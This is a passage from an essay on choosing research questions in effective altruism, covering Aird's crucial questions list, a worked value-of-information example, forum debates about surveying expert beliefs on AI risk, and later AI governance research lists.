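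Narrowing a question can also mean asking for less precision. Aird asks when people will have the most influence over the future. People who think that period has already begun and people who think it is a few decades away might choose much the same work, such as alignment research on current systems. Someone who thinks it is more than a century away might set up a foundation instead. A donor choosing between funding that research and setting up a foundation only needs to know whether the period is decades or centuries away.

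The usual mistake is to take on the whole topic, often because the narrow question seems too small to settle the argument. Cotra gives a reason to choose it anyway. She divides disagreements about subjects like timelines into three types:

- One person knows more facts about something that affects the answer, such as how fast hardware will improve. Good research can settle this, and the other person will often just adopt the new number.
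- One person has modelled something that the other only guessed at, such as how revenue from early AI systems would pay for more AI research. The better model often wins, though the other person may worry that it corrects one simplification while leaving an opposite one in place.
- Two people weigh the same considerations differently. Progress is slow, and an argument that persuades one person may do nothing for the next.

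Cotra thinks most large and lasting disagreements about AI are of the last type, which is why people in effective altruism are drawn to them. She also thinks people invest too little in the first two, where one researcher has a better chance of changing someone's mind.

Lena could take twenty serious accidents in nuclear power, aviation and medicine and count how often a legislature passed binding limits within two years, rather than spend years arguing about whether governments are competent. This would give her a starting estimate that others can check, though she still wouldn't know what governments will do about AI.

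### Naming who would act on the answer

A researcher can be the first person to act on an answer. After months of work on the timing post, Aird commented that he would probably give 10% of the next year's income to people and projects working on current problems, and invest more than that to give later. He planned to choose recipients largely by whether they built capacity for the future, for instance by mentoring new researchers. He admitted that he was giving the 10% partly because he wanted to, and that he might do more good by investing that money too.

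If the answer is for someone else, the choice of reader affects which question is best. Michael Dickens, who had studied the same problem, replied with rough guesses about how much of their money donors should spend each year if they accept the arguments for giving soon. He based the guesses on the annual chances of losing the opportunity to do good:

| Annual chance of | Institution | Individual |
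|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Someone seizing the money | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The donor's values changing for the worse | 0.5% | 5% |
| **Suggested spending rate** | **1.5%** | **6%** |

Suppose the study of endowments shows that Trammell is right and the risk of seizure can be ignored. An institution's rate would then fall by a third, from 1.5% to 1%, while an individual's would fall only from 6% to 5.5%, so the study is much more useful to a foundation. An individual donor would learn more from research on how often people's values change, because those changes account for five of the six percentage points in the individual's rate.

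Aird's advice on high-impact research in *MichaelA’s Quick takes* includes readings on how to write a theory of change, the chain of steps by which research is supposed to affect the world. He also describes a choice between answering questions that decision-makers already have and questions they have not noticed. He thinks the second kind of project is more likely to fail, partly because a researcher can overestimate the question's importance, but that its successes may be larger. For these projects, somebody also has to persuade the decision-makers that the question matters.

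A theory of change often fails at the last step, where the intended reader is "policymakers" or "the community" and no specific person is waiting for the result. Lena can easily test hers before she starts by asking a funder who supports projects like A what they would do if she found that governments acted after fifteen of the twenty accidents, and what they would do if it was two. If the funder would do the same in both cases, only Lena's own choice depends on the study.

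### Comparing it with other uses of your time

Lena now has to decide whether to do the study at all, because the time comes out of her year. All the numbers here are invented. Project A is worth 10 if governments act on clear evidence of AI risk and 1 if they don't. Project B is worth 4 either way. Lena thinks there is a 0.3 probability that governments will act, so:

*Value of A = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7*

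Project B is slightly better. The two projects are equally good when the probability is 1/3, so Lena only needs to know whether it is above or below that.

If she could learn for certain what governments will do, she would choose A 30% of the time and get 10, and choose B the rest of the time and get 4. Her average would be 5.8, which is 1.8 more than she gets by choosing B now, so 1.8 is the most that any study of the question could be worth to her.

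A real study would only move her estimate. Suppose it is equally likely to raise the estimate to 0.5 or lower it to 0.1. At 0.5, project A is worth 5.5 and she switches to it, while at 0.1 she stays with B, which is worth 4. Her average is 4.75, so the study adds 0.75. If a project loses value in proportion to the time taken from it, she can spend up to 0.75 ÷ 4.75 of her year on the study, which is about 16%, or roughly two months.

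| The study moves her estimate to | Value added | Most time worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, either way | 1.8 | 31% of the year |
| 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 0.35 or 0.25 | 0.075 | 2% |
| 0.32 or 0.28 | 0 | None |

The study in the last row adds nothing to Lena's decision because she would choose B whatever she found, though it might still be careful work that improves her estimate. Max Daniel, a researcher who commented on Aird's list, doubted that more research would usually shift estimates of existential risk enough to matter in practice.

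The calculation counts only Lena's own year. If ten people face the same choice and would all trust her result, a study that adds 0.75 for each of them adds 7.5 in total and could be worth most of her year. But she needs good reason to think they would change their plans before she counts them.

### What the list cannot supply

The list has almost nothing on how much progress extra work on a particular research project would bring (its tractability), how few other people are doing it (its neglectedness), or who would be good at it (personal fit). It includes questions about tractability and neglectedness for some broad causes, but the answers depend on the project and change as people move between fields. In a comment on the post, Aird thought that further research would be very unlikely to shift experts' estimates of existential risks by more than a factor of two, and that options often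 differ by more than that in tractability or personal fit.

Personal fit can even change which questions are worth asking. Suppose Lena is a lawyer who would do project B only half as well as assumed above. B is now worth 2 to her, and A is the better choice whenever the probability that governments act is above 1/9. The study that might move her estimate to 0.5 or 0.1 now adds only 0.05, down from 0.75, because A is well ahead and B would barely beat it even if her estimate fell to 0.1, so she should skip the study and start drafting.

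She can test her fit for each project by trying it for a week or two, and find out how neglected it is by asking funders what they already support. Someone with little research experience might do better to work on another person's question for a while. Aird's notes include a call with a research assistant who thought the job had taught him more than a PhD would have, because the senior researcher needed his work and so gave him quick, useful feedback. The drawback was that he hadn't learned to choose projects for himself. Another research assistant replied that the experience depends heavily on the supervisor, and that a bad one can make it a nightmare.

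## How the list was received and what followed

The list has 104 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on posts. Aird's directory of research questions, published three months earlier, has 163. Voting takes only a second, so these scores indicate little beyond approval. The comments under the Convergence Analysis post are more informative because several readers tried to change the list.

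David Manheim called the list "really fantastic" and proposed a larger shared research agenda. He wanted the agenda to list existing work on each question, since researchers had already partly answered some of them. His example was the risk of natural pandemics, on which he had written a paper. Aird replied that his notes already listed such work, including Manheim's paper. He then opened a draft of the post to comments. Manheim had apparently read the list without noticing the notes, and other readers may have missed them too.

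The comment with the most points came from Mike McLaren, who had a background in population biology. He considered inbreeding a minor threat and thought the usual way of calculating a genetic minimum was wrong for this purpose, because it assumes a population that has been stable for a long time. Survivors of a sudden collapse would still carry much of the genetic variation of a population of billions. Each isolated group would lose some of it, but different groups would keep different variants, and a few migrants could spread these again.

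Aird pointed out that the list has a separate question about the population needed for economic specialisation and technology. McLaren replied that this still left out much of what conservation biologists study, such as the break-up of habitats. Aird conceded this and said he knew little about most of the fields the list covers. He encouraged readers who knew more to add questions.

Milan Griffes wanted the list to include research on consciousness and better brain imaging. He argued that without a solid theory of consciousness, views about what matters will keep resting on moral intuitions, and disputes will be hard to resolve. Aird agreed that both would be valuable, though he worried that better imaging might also help a totalitarian government. He had left consciousness out because he saw it as partly a question of values, which the list mostly sets aside. He admitted that the boundary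 was somewhat arbitrary and that consciousness is arguably an empirical matter, but Griffes still considered it a question of strategy.

Griffes has the better case, because the list already includes the question of whether people will create sentient digital beings, perhaps by accident, and nobody can answer that without some view of what makes a system sentient. In 2021 another reader, David Reinstein, suggested the related question of how anyone could tell such beings' good experiences from their bad ones, if they have them.

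### The dispute over surveying beliefs

The commenter Paal_SK was keen on Aird's suggestion of a survey and wanted a thoughtful group of longtermists to answer some of the questions with numbers. He thought a series of surveys and some work in spreadsheets could give a much better picture of what to aim for.

Max Daniel used to think so too. He had run internal surveys on similar questions at the Future of Humanity Institute and at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, and found it very hard to conclude anything from the answers. That was one reason he never published them. He described four problems:

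- It is hard to decide what to ask, for instance how to separate different types of AI risk.
- Respondents interpret a question differently even after the organiser has settled on a definition.
- Their answers usually differ a great deal.
- Many respondents have no stable number in mind, so they make one up, perhaps by answering an easier question instead.

On reflection, Daniel didn't find this surprising. Researchers were still writing long texts on how to classify AI risks, and some had talked for dozens of hours without fully understanding each other. He saw no reason a survey would clear up that confusion, though he made an exception for surveys that put a few carefully chosen questions to a carefully chosen audience.

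Aird asked whether Daniel thought such surveys did harm or just weren't worth the time. Daniel thought most did a little good, but too little to justify the effort. Other people had told him that such surveys could do harm, because readers anchor on the numbers or quote them out of context.

Aird also argued that uncertainty comes in degrees, so even weak evidence can move people slightly closer to the truth. Daniel accepted this for an ideal survey, but thought nobody could separate the signal from the noise in practice.

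Aird had more success arguing that Daniel's disappointing results were worth knowing in themselves, because outsiders might assume that researchers at a leading institute mostly agree about AI risk and can easily define its types. Daniel agreed, but found the message hard to get right, because people might conclude that the researchers know nothing and that their views deserve no weight. He compared them to carpenters, who might answer odd questions about tables badly and still build excellent tables.

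#### Where they agreed

Aird, who maintains a database of existential risk estimates, then asked whether Daniel's doubts applied to it. Daniel thought the database was valuable because it shows how widely the estimates vary.

An average would hide this disagreement. Daniel mentioned that some people put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and others at 10%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for probabilities, is 1%. A survey organiser who reported a single number would have to choose between these averages, and neither matches what anyone in the example believes.

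Daniel used invented numbers to explain why better estimates would rarely change a decision. He said it mostly doesn't matter in practice whether the risk of extinction from AI this century is 8% or 10%. A project that moved most people's estimate to 0.1% would be extremely valuable if that was the best estimate, but he didn't think any such project existed. People who estimate 0.1% and people who estimate 10% already disagree about how to interpret the evidence they have, and he didn't expect more research to resolve most of that disagreement.

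Aird replied that collecting experts' existing views can help inform other people, even if it doesn't change any expert's mind. Most relevant experts are fairly confident that AI is a much larger existential risk than asteroids, but many policymakers and even many longtermists may not know that, and telling them could change their priorities. He agreed that refining the experts' own numbers was much less valuable. Daniel said he roughly agreed and hadn't thought about the value for wider audiences.

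Daniel thought that surveying people who had not researched a risk would not improve estimates of it, or would make them worse. He preferred to have people spend a long time on specific research questions and then ask them. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord as someone whose estimates are informative because he worked on them for a long time. Aird said he was unsure whether surveying more people would help.

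### What later surveys found

Aird and MaxRa later ran a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) asked people who knew about longtermist AI governance how they would feel about funding for 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a particular project.

Two other surveys asked experts about AI safety. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate areas of technical research, and *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) asked which safety practices AI companies should adopt.

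| Survey | Respondents | What they rated | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MichaelA and MaxRa | 107 of 229 (47%) | 53 governance goals, from −3 to +3 | Standard deviation of about 1.3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 (10%) | 105 research areas, from 1 to 5 | Standard deviation of up to 1.7, depending on the area |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | 50 safety practices | Majority in favour of all but one |

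#### The governance survey

Aird's survey avoided some of the problems that Daniel described. Respondents judged a fairly specific proposal, that Open Philanthropy spend $5 million a year on the goal for at least five years. Aird told Hear This Idea he thought they had each spent several hours on their answers. They also said how likely further research or debate was to change each rating, which gives some idea of how firmly they held it. On average, these answers fell roughly in the middle.

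If respondents had spread their answers evenly over the seven-point scale, the standard deviation would have been 2, so 1.3 suggests partial agreement. Aird compared 1.3 to the gap between feeling neutral and feeling a little excited. The best-liked goals included tighter security and monitoring of very large computing clusters, and better coordination between leading AI companies. Respondents disliked more government spending on general AI research and development. Aird thought this was useful to know because some people were pursuing that goal and could now see that others in the field opposed it.

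However, Daniel's problem with definitions also affected the survey. Aird said that respondents were sometimes unsure simply because a goal was vaguely described. The survey also did not specify which plan for avoiding catastrophe to assume, and a goal can help one plan while harming another. For example, making governments more aware of AI risk could help bring about an international treaty, but it could also lead to clumsy rules that disrupt companies' efforts to regulate themselves. If half the respondents had the treaty in mind and half had self-regulation in mind, their average could be close to zero even though nobody was indifferent.

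The answers also became outdated quickly. Respondents gave them in October and November 2022, mostly just before the release of ChatGPT. Some respondents were interested in public advocacy, which surprised Aird at the time but seemed much less surprising a few months later.

Aird and MaxRa at first shared the results only on request. So many people asked that the two apparently reached the limit on sharing the folder with individuals. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, but kept a policy on how readers could share the information.

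#### The technical survey

O'Brien and colleagues defined their terms more tightly. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to score each area's promise out of 25. These definitions make the answers easier to interpret, but 100 deaths is far from an existential catastrophe, so a longtermist can't simply adopt the ranking.

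The ranking is also fragile. The top area, predicting which new abilities appear as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance, and all three gave it 5. If a fourth had given it 3, its score would have dropped to about 19.1, putting it in joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, including evaluating whether AI can automate AI research, which by late 2026 was at the centre of the argument about timelines.

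Agreement varied a lot between areas. The sixteen people who rated work on detecting hidden abilities in models gave similar ratings. Twelve people rated work on building verifiable and robust AI architectures, and their ratings were more spread out than if they had used all five points of the scale equally often. Many of those ratings were near the two ends of the scale, so their average is of little use to a funder.

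The survey roughly followed Daniel's advice to ask people who have worked on a question, since the invitations went mainly to people who had written key papers, and they were encouraged to rate only areas they knew. However, people may favour their own field. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable, but this is weaker evidence if they were mostly rating their own areas, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous.

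Schuett and colleagues found far more agreement, probably because they asked an easier question. An expert can support risk assessments, outside audits and dozens of other practices without ranking them, so someone with a year to work on one of them still has to choose which.

The later surveys support Daniel's warnings about vague questions and about averages that hide disagreement, but they also support Aird's view that the results can be useful to people who don't know what others in the field think. Asking which work to fund seems more useful than asking for the probability of extinction, because the answers bear more directly on a decision someone has to make. The best test of usefulness would be whether a funder made different grants because of the ratings.

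### Whether anyone used the list

There is some evidence that people used individual questions. McLaren wrote his comment after seeing someone elsewhere take up the question about minimum population, within two months of the post. But links, mentions and inclusion on reading lists do not show that anyone chose a project because of the list.

In September 2020, five weeks after he published the list, Aird asked readers to fill out an anonymous survey about the quality and impact of his writing in general (Aird, 2020, *Please take a survey on the quality/impact of things I've written*). He was deciding whether research was the right career for him, and thought the feedback he already had was too positive because most of it came from people who had chosen to contact him under their own names.

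In his summary of the first 21 responses, nine people said something of his had affected their beliefs, though usually only slightly, and five described an effect on their decisions or plans. Respondents found his collections and summaries very useful, but some were less impressed by his original research. Aird had expected a difference in that direction but was surprised by its size. His examples of influential work include the directory and the database of risk estimates, but not the crucial questions list.

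Aird pointed out that the sample was small and self-selected. One reader added that original research, even when it is good, is usually useful to fewer people than a summary because its audience is narrower. Aird also noticed that his original research seemed to have helped him get jobs and grants, while he had no sign that the collections had. Researchers who make lists may therefore get little career benefit from them, even if readers value them.

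### Later lists

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much shorter list of 11 questions, all about AI, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). He explains what people could do with an answer to each. For example, if aligning AI turns out to be very hard, funders could put their money into persuading companies and governments to coordinate. They could instead support the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely if alignment is easier.

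Karnofsky also gives readers a low-commitment way to test whether they are suited to this work. Aird's list has no such test. He suggests they first try to imagine spending a day on a question, then read enough to start, then set aside a real day and see whether they manage two hours of focused work. Anyone who gets that far can try four weeks, aiming for about 60 focused hours. Karnofsky expects most people to stop before the four-week stage.

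He argues against searching for new crucial considerations. As far as he could tell, people had identified all the major ones very early and had found no others of similar importance for over a decade. He also thinks that if transformative AI is likely this century, making it go well is a good way to prepare for almost any problem discovered later, because a wiser and more powerful civilisation could deal with such problems better.

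This in effect answers one of Aird's questions, about how often people have discovered new risks and causes and how that rate is changing. The track record is reasonable evidence, but weaker if few people were looking. The second argument depends on short timelines, so someone who expects transformative AI in 200 years has more reason to keep searching. Karnofsky accepts that the search could still be the most valuable work.

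He also prefers to tackle a big question directly, whereas many researchers would start with a small piece of it. He thinks this teaches people to skip details that don't affect the answer, and that others can use a rough report on the whole question to see which details to study. This approach may suit someone with months to spare and a tolerance for vague problems, but he agrees that smaller projects are good practice.

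Karnofsky's list also shows that links are weak evidence that people worked on a list's questions. About 40 other posts and comments link to it, but Caleb Parikh, who was considering grants for this kind of research, commented that he had met many people who wanted others to try the questions but few who had put substantial effort into them. In at least one clear exception, a reader announced in the comments that he would work on the question of which kinds of alignment research are both useful and easy to join, and later returned with two posts on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

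By 2023 Aird was co-leading a team of about eight people at Rethink Priorities. They were compiling another list, of policies that the US government could adopt within five to ten years to reduce AI risk. He had also started to organise the subject differently from the 2020 list, which breaks big questions into smaller ones. He told Hear This Idea that researchers should begin with several "theories of victory", meaning broad accounts of how humanity might get through the development of advanced AI safely. One theory is an international system that monitors AI development, and another is that the leading companies put safety first and coordinate among themselves. He said researchers should then work out which goals each theory requires, and which actions would achieve those goals.

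*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a similar approach on a larger scale. It groups about 400 questions mainly under four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
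- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

Grouping the questions this way makes it easier to see what each is for. For instance, the question of how governments could monitor computing power matters for enforcing a halt, and the question of how to measure the US lead matters for a national project. The team acknowledges that many of the questions are still one or two steps away from a well-defined research project.

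Aird tried to cover the questions that divide longtermists without saying which side he took. The institute's team openly favours a halt and considers the risk in the other three scenarios unacceptable, which affects its choice of questions. A researcher who thinks governments will never agree to a halt can still find work under the other scenarios, but part of that work is about how to move from those scenarios to an Off Switch.
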